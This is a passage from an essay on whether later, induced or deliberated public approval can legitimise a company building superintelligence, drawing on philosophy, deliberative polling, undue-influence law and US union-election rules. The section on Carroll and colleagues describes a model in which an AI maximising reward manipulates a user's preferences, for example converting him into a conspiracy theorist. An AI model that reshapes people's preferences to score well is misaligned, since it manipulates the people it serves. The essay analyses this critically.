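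Philosophers disagree about whether consent can come after the act. Howard cites Douglas Husak, who doubts that it can, and Eric Chwang, who defends the idea, but avoids the dispute by discussing endorsement instead. The doubt is understandable, because a surgeon who operates without permission has already wronged his patient. She can later forgive him or decide not to sue, but he still didn't have her permission when he operated.

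The law lets some approvals apply retroactively. If an employee signs a contract without authority, the employer can often ratify it later, which makes it binding as if the employee had been authorised all along. The employer can also refuse, but the public cannot effectively refuse the company's system if nobody can switch it off.

People can also be glad of a result without endorsing the decision that led to it. In one of Howard's examples, a parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent shouldn't have gambled. Similarly, if the company took a one in ten risk of killing everyone and the danger passed, people could enjoy the cures and still condemn the company for taking the risk. Later approval is a particularly bad test of such a gamble because people can be polled only if they survive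 it.

Later approval might still permit what the company does next. Pettigrew thought Holt could validly consent to a second child after unjust pressure to have the first. Similarly, people who have come to value a superintelligence could perhaps permit the company to keep running it, without having permitted the company to build it.

### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies decisions that change the person who makes them. Friedman (2015) quotes Paul's definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes your point of view enough to revise your core preferences. Falling in love for the first time can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

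Under ordinary decision theory, people should choose whatever they most prefer, which is little help when the choice will change their preferences. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who values close friends and voluntary work more than raising a child, but knows that after adopting a child he would value being a parent more. It isn't clear which preferences he should act on. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that transformative experiences also limit how well people can plan collectively. Superintelligence could well be transformative for a whole population.

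Pettigrew then supposes that a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push this person into adopting a child. The person comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what the government did. This passes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which is whether people approve of the influence and its result in their own judgement. Yet the government seems to have violated his autonomy. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with either option.

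Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains how someone can reasonably be glad of a choice she shouldn't have made. A fourteen-year-old considers having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited, even if she thinks her life would have gone better. Her love for that particular child will make her preference reasonable, but she doesn't have that reason now. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that instead.

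People who grow up with superintelligence may build their work and friendships around it. They could reasonably be horrified at the thought of losing it, but that wouldn't show that people today ought to want it.

### A worked example

Suppose the public rates two options, building superintelligence and not building it, from 0 to 10. Only the first would change people's preferences.

| | Building | Not building |
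|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 2 | 6 |
| Preferences formed after building | 7 | 3 |

A judge who uses present preferences rejects the plan, because building gets 2 and not building gets 6. If she instead judges each option by the preferences people would have after choosing it, she accepts the plan, because building gets 7 and not building gets 6. If she requires both sets of preferences to agree, she gets no verdict.

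The chief executive will favour comparing 7 with 6, since this respects what people will think whichever option they get. But the two numbers may not be comparable, because a change in what people care about could also change how generously they score. Harman gives another reason for doubt, using the example of a mother of four who knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child, and only mildly glad that she was sensible if she doesn't. Harman thinks she still shouldn't have the child. Similarly, people might be more enthusiastic about a superintelligence if they had one than about a peaceful life if they didn't, even though the peaceful life was the better choice.

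Pettigrew prefers a compromise, which he developed in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person as a series of selves, somewhat like the members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their scores. Each option is scored by the person's past and present selves and by the future selves who would exist if she chose it. If we leave out the past and give present preferences a share *w* of the weight, the scores are:

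building = 2*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 5*w*

not building = 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

Building wins only if *w* is less than one fifth. With equal weights it scores 4.5 and loses. But if each year of life counts equally, and the new preferences would last forty times as long as the present ones will continue, building wins easily. Past preferences also matter in the company's case, because they include what people wanted before its campaign. If people liked the plan even less at that time, counting those preferences would weaken the case for building.

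Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights open, so his method shows what two judges disagree about but doesn't settle it. It also treats the public as one person, although some people who object now will die before the others come to approve.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, suggests we may not need a single answer to whether such a change is good for people. She argues that an adaptive preference can be good for someone from her later standpoint and objectionable from her earlier one. That seems a fair description of the table, but a legislature still has to decide whether to license the plan.

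### Formal models of changing preferences

Economists and AI researchers have built rules like these into formal models. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker assumes that people come to value an arrangement more once they live under it. He calls such preferences adaptive, but in a wider sense than the one used for the translator and the fox. In his sense, a family that grows fond of its new house has adaptive preferences even if it could easily move.

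Under this assumption, people who would choose to move from one arrangement to another won't want to go back afterwards. Howard mentions Milo in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, whose preferences work the opposite way. He longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out, so no sequence of moves would count as progress for him. Von Weizsäcker argues that, for people with adaptive preferences, a series of changes can count as progress if they favour each step before taking it.

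The preferences in the table are adaptive in this sense, since people with superintelligence want to keep it and people without it want to stay without it. But this doesn't help the chief executive, because von Weizsäcker's test depends on what people want before each step, and people reject the plan at that point.

*Endogenous preferences*, a paper in constitutional economics (the study of the rules that people would agree to live under), criticises von Weizsäcker for focusing on external conditions, especially competition between those who try to influence people. It argues that he neglects the abilities people need to reflect on their own preferences. For example, a school could offer pupils assistants from five rival companies without teaching them to question what the assistants encourage them to want.

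In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an AI that can change the person it serves. In a standard Markov decision process, a system moves between states by taking actions, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

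In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. If it counts only his final preferences, it will convert him even when it plans only one step ahead.

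Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this, provided that he starts out as he is. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, pulling him back if he begins to recover. Initial preferences can also lead to misery. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. A public could likewise approve superintelligence in advance and regret it ever after, so present approval isn't infallible either.

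Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which counts a plan as unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences that people could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. By this rule the company may not build, because present preferences rate building at 2 and doing nothing at 6. Doing nothing always passes, because it is compared only with itself. Requiring both sets of preferences to agree gave no verdict before, and it gives a clear one now only because the rule makes doing nothing the default. If building were the default, the same rule would forbid stopping it, because later preferences rate not building lower than building, at 3.

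Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe both influence that seems sinister and influence that seems welcome. The scores in the table would fit a village that distrusts schools and later treasures them, but also a town where somebody has drugged the water supply. A judge has to know how the preferences changed to tell these cases apart.

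### When later approval is evidence

Later approval can be evidence that an act was good, even if it isn't permission. Harman thinks that expecting to be glad you did something is normally a decent reason to do it. If she works on a paper instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. The reason fails if her gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It also fails if she would be glad only because she loved someone the choice had shaped, or because she couldn't identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

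Howard is stricter, and puts the burden on whoever makes the decision. Howard holds that later attitudes support an act if people would reasonably be glad of it and would also reasonably regret the alternative. Clean water passes this test, because towns that get it are glad and towns without it wish they had it. Superintelligence fails in the worked example, because people would be glad either way. Howard warns that this doesn't make both options acceptable, and that the decision then has to rest on other grounds.

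We can sometimes observe both attitudes. For about seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city. It then stopped the charge and held a referendum, in which a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. The voters had lived both with and without the charge and could still have rejected it, so their approval was much better evidence than approval of a charge that nobody could remove.

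It also helps to know whether people came to approve because they learned something or because they changed what they care about. Suppose a man opposes superintelligence because he expects to lose his job. If he keeps the job and comes to approve, he has learned that his prediction was wrong, and the plan has turned out well by his original standards. If he loses the job and now says that work never mattered much, his approval is weaker evidence that the act was justified. A pollster could record people's objections before the act and check later which ones the outcome had resolved.

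Approval might rise somewhat even if the system were nothing special. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Many people's views on superintelligence are probably weak or uncertain too. But the research concerns people who chose for themselves, so the effect may be smaller when a company chooses for them.

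### What irreversibility changes

The chief executive's argument is weaker if nobody can undo the act, even if we accept his way of scoring. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will come to rate life with superintelligence at 7, and a 20% chance that they will rate it at 0.

| | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Build, with no way back | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6 |
| Build, and return to the present if it goes badly | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 |
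| Don't build | 6.0 |

Building is the better bet if people can go back without loss, but it is worse than not building if they can't, even though they would be glad of it four times out of five. Parents can reasonably gamble on piano lessons because a child who hates the piano can give it up. Howard also describes a circus clown whose father broke his legs so that he would walk comically. In old age the clown blessed his father for it, but the injury could not have been undone if he had hated being a clown.

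Permanence also makes it dangerous to add up satisfaction over time. Suppose people score each year separately. They score the first year with superintelligence at 2, before their preferences have changed, and every later year at 7. Each year without it scores 6. After five years both totals are 30, and from the sixth year on, the total with superintelligence is higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple model in which preferences can change only once and can't change back. If people would be more satisfied on average after the change, by any fixed margin, a system that adds up their satisfaction will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. So under this rule, a small permanent gain in contentment, even one produced by a drug, can outweigh any finite objection that people have now.

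The company can reply that not building is irreversible too. Someone who dies of a disease that superintelligence would have cured can't be brought back, and can't object to the delay afterwards. A judge should give such deaths serious weight, but a country that waits can usually still build later.

If the company expects people's preferences to change, it can tell them beforehand and ask whether they accept the change. A pollster might say, "After some years, most people may be content to let machines make the important decisions. Would you want to become like that?" Pettigrew considers a similar proposal for individuals, that they choose the preferences they would prefer to have. He objects that these preferences about preferences often change too. For example, a person who adopts a child will also come to prefer being someone who values parenthood. But the pollster asks while people can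 still refuse, and what they would say afterwards can't give the company the permission it needs now.

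## Testing approval through informed deliberation

If a pollster asks people whether they would want to become content with letting machines make the important decisions, most will answer within seconds, and few will have thought about it before. To get better answers, someone judging public approval can give people reliable information, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and then ask again. If approval of the company's plan collapses, the earlier approval probably depended on people not having heard the other side.

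James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed a method for doing this. He distinguishes raw opinion, what people say when first asked, from considered opinion, what they say after balanced information and discussion. *What is Deliberative Polling?*, from his research group, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes ordinary poll answers as "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". It doesn't blame the respondents, who have little reason to study policies that their individual opinions hardly affect.

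Most of the evidence about public opinion on AI, including the polls in which most Americans said it was moving too fast, records opinions that haven't been tested by informed deliberation. Those Americans may well be right. Someone who distrusts AI companies because of what social media did to her children may have a good reason that she has never had to defend. But the polls can't show what she would think after hearing the best reply.

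### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll usually has these steps.

1. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population, often several hundred people.
2. Participants answer a first survey before they read anything.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance, and the organisers publish it.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A trained moderator makes sure that everyone gets to speak, and the groups don't have to agree.
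5. Each group writes questions and puts them to experts who disagree with each other.
6. Participants privately answer the first survey again.
7. A control group, which took no part in the event, answers both surveys.

Fishkin and Luskin call the reading, discussion and questioning the "deliberative treatment". Every participant gets all of it, so the results don't show which part changed people's minds.

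Suppose a scandal that week lowers approval of the company's plan from 62% to 59% in the control group, while approval among participants falls from 62% to 51%. The scandal probably explains 3 points of the participants' 11-point drop, and deliberation explains the other 8. The sample's considered approval is still 51%, since the scandal is part of what people now know. With 500 participants, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a result of 61% wouldn't safely clear a 60% threshold.

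### Earlier polls

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, according to Participedia, when 301 people spent two days discussing crime. The Texas polls of the 1990s are more relevant to the company because their sponsors had a stake in the outcome. State regulators required electricity companies to consult their customers about future supplies, and eight companies sponsored deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

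The companies didn't control everything. Consumer and environmental groups helped check the briefings, and regulators came to answer questions. But the customers' choice of a more expensive option shouldn't be given too much weight, because a utility that can pass its costs on to customers may be happy to hear that they will pay more.

America in One Room, held in 2019, was larger and had no such sponsor. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a sample of 523 registered voters from 47 states and a control group of 844. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, analyses the results. Participants spent a long weekend discussing immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. At the start, Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals.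 Afterwards they were closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19. In a later essay in Persuasion, the organisers claim significant depolarisation on all 26, especially among people who began with the most extreme views, so the count seems to depend on how one measures it.

It is less clear how long such changes last. A PolicyEd teaching page (2022) includes a question for students about why participants eventually "went back to their old views". But in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that participants and the control group differed significantly in voting intention about a year later. Both could be true, because someone can return to her old view of a tax and still judge candidates differently.

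This fading means that a legislature can't treat one weekend's result as a lasting opinion, even among the participants. It doesn't prove that their considered opinion was mistaken. The effects of persuasive chatbots fade too, and participants go home to the same news and neighbours as before.

### Deliberations about AI

No deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have considered whether anyone should build superintelligence. AI developers have sponsored or organised several such events on narrower subjects, and Meta has been the most active. Its forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices is the best documented of the recent events.

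Meta organised the forum with Stanford's lab in November 2025, and 319 Americans took part. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Software developed at Stanford moderated the small groups, managing the speaker queue and prompting quiet participants to talk (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| American participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
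| thought AI had positive impacts on their lives | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| opposed glasses that always process their surroundings and decide when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| supported having no rules for glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people use glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |

Some of the forum's results went against what Meta, as a maker of AI glasses, might want. Participants turned against the most autonomous glasses and became less willing to do without rules. But they also became more positive about AI, as did participants in all nine other national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

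A company could quote the rising approval of AI and leave out the demand for rules. Approval may have risen because participants learned about real benefits, or simply because they enjoyed the event, which 87% of the Americans considered valuable. The American control group answered both surveys, but the report gives its results only for the first, so readers can't subtract any change that would have happened without the event.

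People also learned less than one might hope. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%, but only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. If the knowledge test in the specification for the company's plan had included that question, the result wouldn't have counted.

Another forum that month involved six companies, Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but were open to using agents for them with safeguards such as asking for approval before finalising an action.

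Academics and nonprofits vetted the briefing. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, wasn't entirely an outsider, since its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says it joined the companies in convening people. The agenda is a bigger limitation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that the companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These questions make sense for a company designing a product, but someone who thinks nobody should build such agents would have trouble answering them.

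Two public deliberations have dealt with how AI should be used and regulated, without asking for permission to build anything. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives samples of 202 people nationally and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In Switzerland, a university research centre helped to run a citizens' assembly, a smaller body whose members write recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes how 40 randomly selected residents produced 20 proposals for responsible AI.

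In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a much larger, worldwide consultation. She asks AI companies to begin it through their own chatbots, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. Online deliberation among people would follow, then citizens' assemblies and referendums where possible. One question she would ask is what AI should never be allowed to do, which would at least let people object to superintelligence.

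Landemore accepts that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. Users don't represent humanity, and if a single model drafted the result, the process would depend on the company that built the model. She hopes the later stages would correct this. They might, but everyone else would be arguing about whatever was in the first draft, which would be written by systems whose makers want approval. A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposed a citizens' assembly independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly seems a better place to ask about superintelligence.

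### What it means for approval to survive

The philosopher Christopher King helps explain why surviving deliberation should matter. In *Economic theories of democratic legitimacy* (2012), he criticises the view, which he finds in Posner, that political power is legitimate if people widely and voluntarily accept it. His first objection resembles Williams's critical theory principle, since a power that got people to accept it would be justifying itself. He also argues that the view would permit coercion only where everyone already agrees and nobody needs it. Coercing people who disagree does require justification, and he thinks they are owed reasons they could accept.

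A deliberative poll gives opponents a chance to demand such reasons and to answer them. If approval of the company's plan is still 62% afterwards, the company can reasonably deny that this approval depends on people never having heard an objection, but it can't claim that the approval is free of its influence. Participants have spent eight years watching the company's films and using its helpful assistants, and a weekend of deliberation may correct their beliefs about cures without changing what they have come to enjoy or fear.

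The judge can partly measure this. In the earlier example, approval was 62% in districts that had the company's campaign and 44% in districts that didn't. Suppose the judge holds a deliberative poll in both groups of districts.

| | First survey | After deliberation, case A | After deliberation, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the campaign | 62% | 49% | 60% |
| Districts without it | 44% | 47% | 43% |
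| Difference | 18 points | 2 points | 17 points |

In case A, the difference almost disappears, which suggests that the campaign worked mostly through beliefs that information could correct. In case B, the approval and nearly all of the company's effect remain. Somebody who looked only at the first row would think the plan had passed a demanding test, but people who weren't exposed to the campaign went through the same test and still rejected the plan.

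Case B doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Living with the company's assistants may have taught people something true that others can't learn in a weekend. The judge would still have to examine how the campaign worked and who controlled the replies to it.

### Objections to the method

Critics argue that a briefing shapes preferences just as a film does. The organisers usually answer that the material is balanced and that participants agree. In a Stanford University Q&A about a later poll on climate change, they report that participants consistently rate the briefings and experts very highly. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out, and participants in persuasion experiments were bad at recognising false claims.

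A better reply is that opponents helped write the briefing. If the company's engineers and its fiercest critics both accept a twelve-page briefing as fair, neither can easily blame it for the result. But balance is harder to define for superintelligence than for a tax. Even an equal split, with six pages on cures and six on extinction, could suggest that the two are equally likely, which nobody knows. The judge could write two acceptable briefings, give each to a random half of the groups, and see how far the results differ. If approval is 64% with one and 48% with the other, people don't yet have a stable considered opinion.

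Group pressure is another worry. Sunstein has long argued that when like-minded people talk to each other, they tend to become more extreme. In a deliberative poll, people with different views share a group, and nobody has to reveal their final answer. One such poll, America in One Room, brought the parties closer together. But two sides can also converge because disagreeing is awkward, or because one confident participant persuades the rest. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so anyone judging the result can check whether small initial differences in support between groups grew much larger.

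Self-selection is harder to deal with. A random invitation doesn't produce a random sample if only some people accept, and those who will spend a weekend discussing AI may be unusually curious or trusting. In the wearables forum, participants and the control group were similar in age, sex, education and where they lived. Their opinions were similar too, although participants were initially less willing to let the AI assistant set rules for using the glasses. That comparison is useful, but everyone in the control group had also agreed to take part in a study. The judge could ask people who decline the invitation to answer the first survey, and pay participants enough to attract some who wouldn't otherwise come. She still couldn't find out how people who stayed home would have responded to the arguments.

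Critics also object that participants no longer resemble the public once they have deliberated. Fishkin can accept this, since the method is meant to make people better informed. But then it isn't obvious why the participants' opinion should count as the public's.

### When the sample and the public disagree

Suppose that 40% of the public supports the company's plan, but 65% of participants support it after deliberating. The 65% figure is an estimate of what the public would think after deliberating, even if the company announces it as what the public really thinks. Hypothetical consent can't override an actual refusal. The public didn't choose the participants as representatives, and nobody gave them the power to decide. The company can publish the arguments that persuaded them and then ask the public again.

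Now suppose instead that 62% of the public supports the plan but only 45% of participants do. A critic who says the plan must stop seems to be doing what the company did, putting a few hundred people's opinion in place of everyone's.

I think the cases differ because the company is asking for permission, so it needs reasonably well-informed approval from the public. In the first case only the sample has approved, and in the second the public's approval seems to depend on not having heard something. Even if the participants' rejection isn't a veto, it therefore gives the judge a reason to find out what changed their minds, tell the public, and hold another vote before anybody takes an irreversible step.

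British Columbia did something like this when it considered changing how it elects its legislature. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of about 160 people studied the question for most of a year and recommended a new voting system almost unanimously. The government put the proposal to a referendum in 2005. It won nearly 58% of the vote but needed 60%, so the old system stayed. Someone who regrets that result could still think the assembly had no right to impose its view.

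The same requirement should apply to a permanent ban on superintelligence. If a sample came to favour such a ban and the public didn't, campaigners would have a good argument to take to voters, but they couldn't claim the public's approval.

Percentages can also mislead because deliberation usually reduces the number of people who say they don't know, so support can rise without anyone becoming keener. In the wearables forum, support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, while "don't know" fell from 10.6% to 3.2% and the average rating of the proposal didn't change significantly. Under a rule that counts "don't know" as no approval, the company could gain several points because people had formed an opinion. That gain is legitimate if they considered both sides, but the judge should also publish the number of opponents.

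### How a sponsor could steer the result

Participedia's article warns that deliberative polling could become an instrument of political elites. A company could use it that way without bribing anyone, by influencing the result through ordinary design decisions. The table lists the main decisions and what someone judging the poll could look for.

| Decision | How a sponsor could use it | How this would show |
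|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask how to build superintelligence, not whether to | No answer rejects the plan |
| Recruitment | Invite its own customers, or pay too little to attract busy people | Those who decline gave different answers in the first survey |
| Briefing | Describe the benefits vividly and the risks vaguely | Critics refuse to endorse it, or a second briefing gives a different result |
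| Experts | Choose weak speakers for the other side | The other side didn't pick its own speakers |
| Moderation | Allow more time for some arguments, or summarise them unevenly | Recordings show it, or results vary by moderator |
| Timing | Hold the poll just after a breakthrough or a large campaign | The result changes when another sample deliberates later |
| Publication | Release only the favourable answers | Questions in the survey are missing from the report |

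The choice of question matters most, because a fair discussion can't fix an agenda that leaves out refusal. For some questions, participants in the Meta forum had to imagine a future in which people commonly wear AI glasses. This helps show what rules people would want in that future, but a similar question about superintelligence would leave out refusal more subtly, by inviting people to treat its arrival as settled. Anyone judging public approval should also ask what people would want if governments could prevent superintelligence.

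Moderation by software needs particular attention. In the wearables forum, 20% of American participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, although over 90% thought it gave everyone a chance to participate. Some of the 20% may have been thinking of its prompts to consider opposing arguments, which are a normal part of moderation. But if the company supplied the software for a poll on its own plan, the same figure would be a reason to check the transcripts for attempts to sway participants.

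Selective publication is hard to detect from a single report, because each poll might be honest. Suppose considered approval is really 56%. A poll of 500 people would then have about a 4% chance of showing 60% or more. If the company commissioned ten such polls, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one reached the 60% threshold, and the company could publish that one. To prevent this, the judge can require the company to register every poll and its questions in advance, and have someone else hold the data. Meta is supporting a group of independent researchers who will evaluate the data from its forums, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Their evaluation helps, but it would be a stronger check if the researchers didn't have Meta's support.

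Sponsors can also affect the research itself. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ideas behind citizens' assemblies have inspired AI laboratories to fund research on AI and democracy. The results may also influence chatbot design. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that an AI system should influence people's views roughly as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. If developers adopted that standard and had also steered the poll, their chatbots could meet the standard by steering people in the same direction.

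The company can still pay for the deliberative poll. A good one is expensive, and it seems fair for the party that wants permission to bear the cost. The company could pay into a fund run by a public body that neither it nor its opponents control. That body would hire the organisers, approve the questions and publish the results, and the company would have no right to cancel the poll after seeing the first survey.

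## Setting the burden of proof and reaching a verdict

Even when an independent body runs the poll, the judge may never find out exactly why people approve of the company's plan. She needs a rule for deciding who loses when the evidence is incomplete, which lawyers call the burden of proof. If critics have to prove that the approval is unsound, the company benefits from every gap in the evidence, including the ones it created by keeping its records private. Missing evidence counts against the company if it has to prove that the approval is sound.

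Courts have long had to judge approval obtained by an interested party, though mostly in disputes about homes, workplaces and shares.

### A wife's signature

In England, a person can escape a contract or take back a gift if someone used undue influence to get their agreement. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each one, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence. Mrs Etridge lost, but four of the other wives won.

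Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, started from the ordinary rule that whoever alleges a wrong must prove it. But a wife can shift the burden. She must prove that she trusted her husband to manage her financial affairs, or that he had gained power over her. She must also prove that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as affection don't readily account for it. The court will then normally infer undue influence unless the other side produces satisfactory evidence against it. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without the second requirement, every Christmas present from a child to a parent would be suspect. He added that the worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation has to be.

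A critic of the company could try to prove something similar. The company's exclusive contracts with schools might show that it had power over what people heard. The critic would find it harder to show that the public's approval calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts usually doesn't call for one, since the family may live on the business. Similarly, people who hope for cures have an ordinary reason to accept some danger.

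The case is more useful for what it requires of the banks, which hadn't pressured anybody. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the risk, usually by getting a solicitor to confirm having advised her. The bank doesn't have to investigate the marriage, but if it skips these steps and the husband did use undue influence, it can lose its security.

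The courts have kept this trigger simple. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), a couple had remortgaged their home for £384,000, and the bank understood that £39,500 of this would pay off the man's own debts. The lower courts had treated the loan as joint borrowing, which requires no special steps. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a bank must take these steps if more than a trivial part of a loan pays one partner's debts, because a lender can't judge how much influence one partner has over the other.

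Like the bank, a legislature that licensed superintelligence would be relying on approval that somebody else had obtained. The law could require it to take steps such as publishing a neutral account of the risks and holding a deliberative poll whenever an asker with a financial stake has campaigned for that approval. The requirement would apply even if nobody had shown that the asker behaved badly.

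Such steps can become a formality. The wives' lawyers called the legal advice a charade, because solicitors often gave it perfunctorily and the banks knew it. Lord Nicholls conceded that even good advice may not be enough, since a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence. But he thought that questioning every wife about her marriage would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. Academic lawyers have complained that the judgment doesn't settle whether undue influence is about one person's bad conduct or the other's impaired consent. Duty-first and awareness-first accounts of deception disagree about much the same question.

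The comparison with a national vote fails in two ways. A court can ask one woman how she came to sign her guarantee and, if it believes her, cancel it without affecting anyone else's contracts. Nobody can question a whole electorate, and a licence to build superintelligence can't be valid for some citizens and void for others.

### A laboratory for union elections

American union elections are closer to a national vote, because many people answer the same question by secret ballot. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, supervises them and certifies the results. In the General Shoe case of 1948, a union had lost an election at a factory in Pulaski, Tennessee, where the company's president had lectured employees about their support for the union. The Board found that no unfair labor practice had been proved, but it cancelled the result anyway. As the Federalist Society's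 *The NLRB's Laboratory Conditions Are Overdue for Inspection* recounts, the Board said its job was to provide a laboratory for finding out what employees want, under conditions as nearly ideal as possible. If conditions fall too far below that standard, employees must vote again.

According to the NLRB's *Election-related content*, objectors need only show that misconduct "may have affected the outcome", not that it changed the result. The Board may cancel an election because someone gave employees a benefit, addressed them at a mass meeting in the 24 hours before the vote, or held long conversations on any subject with people waiting to vote.

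The Board is much more lenient about misleading claims. Under a 1962 rule, it would cancel an election over a serious untruth, deliberate or not, if the untruth was likely to matter and the other side had no time to reply. It finally abandoned that rule in the 1982 Midland National case. The University of Houston Law Center's *Protecting The Right Of Self-Organization* quotes the Board's reason, that employees are "mature individuals" who can recognise propaganda and discount it. The Board still objects to forged documents that prevent voters from recognising propaganda.

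Unions benefit from this rule too. The Justice Department's *TEGLVI Environmental Servs., Inc. v. NLRB* describes a union flyer that misrepresented the Board's neutrality. The Board let the election stand because employees could see that the flyer came from the union.

If these rules applied to the company, its misleading claims probably wouldn't cancel the vote, but its cheap assistants might, because they are a benefit. Philosophers usually regard deception as the more serious threat to consent, but the rules are stricter about benefits because an employer who can give workers a benefit can usually also take it away. In 1964 the Supreme Court compared a well-timed benefit to a fist inside a velvet glove. A company has some of the same power once schools and clinics depend on its assistants.

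Critics say that the Board has no clear authority for the doctrine and applies it inconsistently. Gardner, in *N.L.R.B. Campaign Propaganda*, notes that Midland National was the Board's third change of policy on campaign falsehoods in five years, and that each change came just after the president appointed new members. The Federalist Society essay argues that the phrase "laboratory conditions" appears nowhere in the law, that the doctrine threatens free speech, and that the Board treats employers more harshly than unions. The essay is one-sided, but the penalties do differ. An employer's misconduct can lead to an order to bargain with a union that lost the election, whereas a union's misconduct risks only another election.

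The doctrine is still in force, and the main dispute is about what the Board may do after it cancels a result. In its 2023 Cemex decision, the Board said that when an employer's violations of labor law spoil an election, it would normally order the employer to bargain with the union. A federal appeals court rejected that approach in March 2026 because the Board had made a general rule under the guise of deciding a single dispute, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections* (2026) reports. In April another appeals court upheld the order against Cemex itself, but it relied on an older standard from 1969, according to Proskauer's *Cemex Status Quo* (2026). The Supreme Court then declined to hear Cemex's appeal, as Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case* reports. The Board may soon drop the rule. Since August, Republican members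 have had the three votes that the Board customarily requires to overturn a precedent, and Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) lists Cemex among the likely targets.

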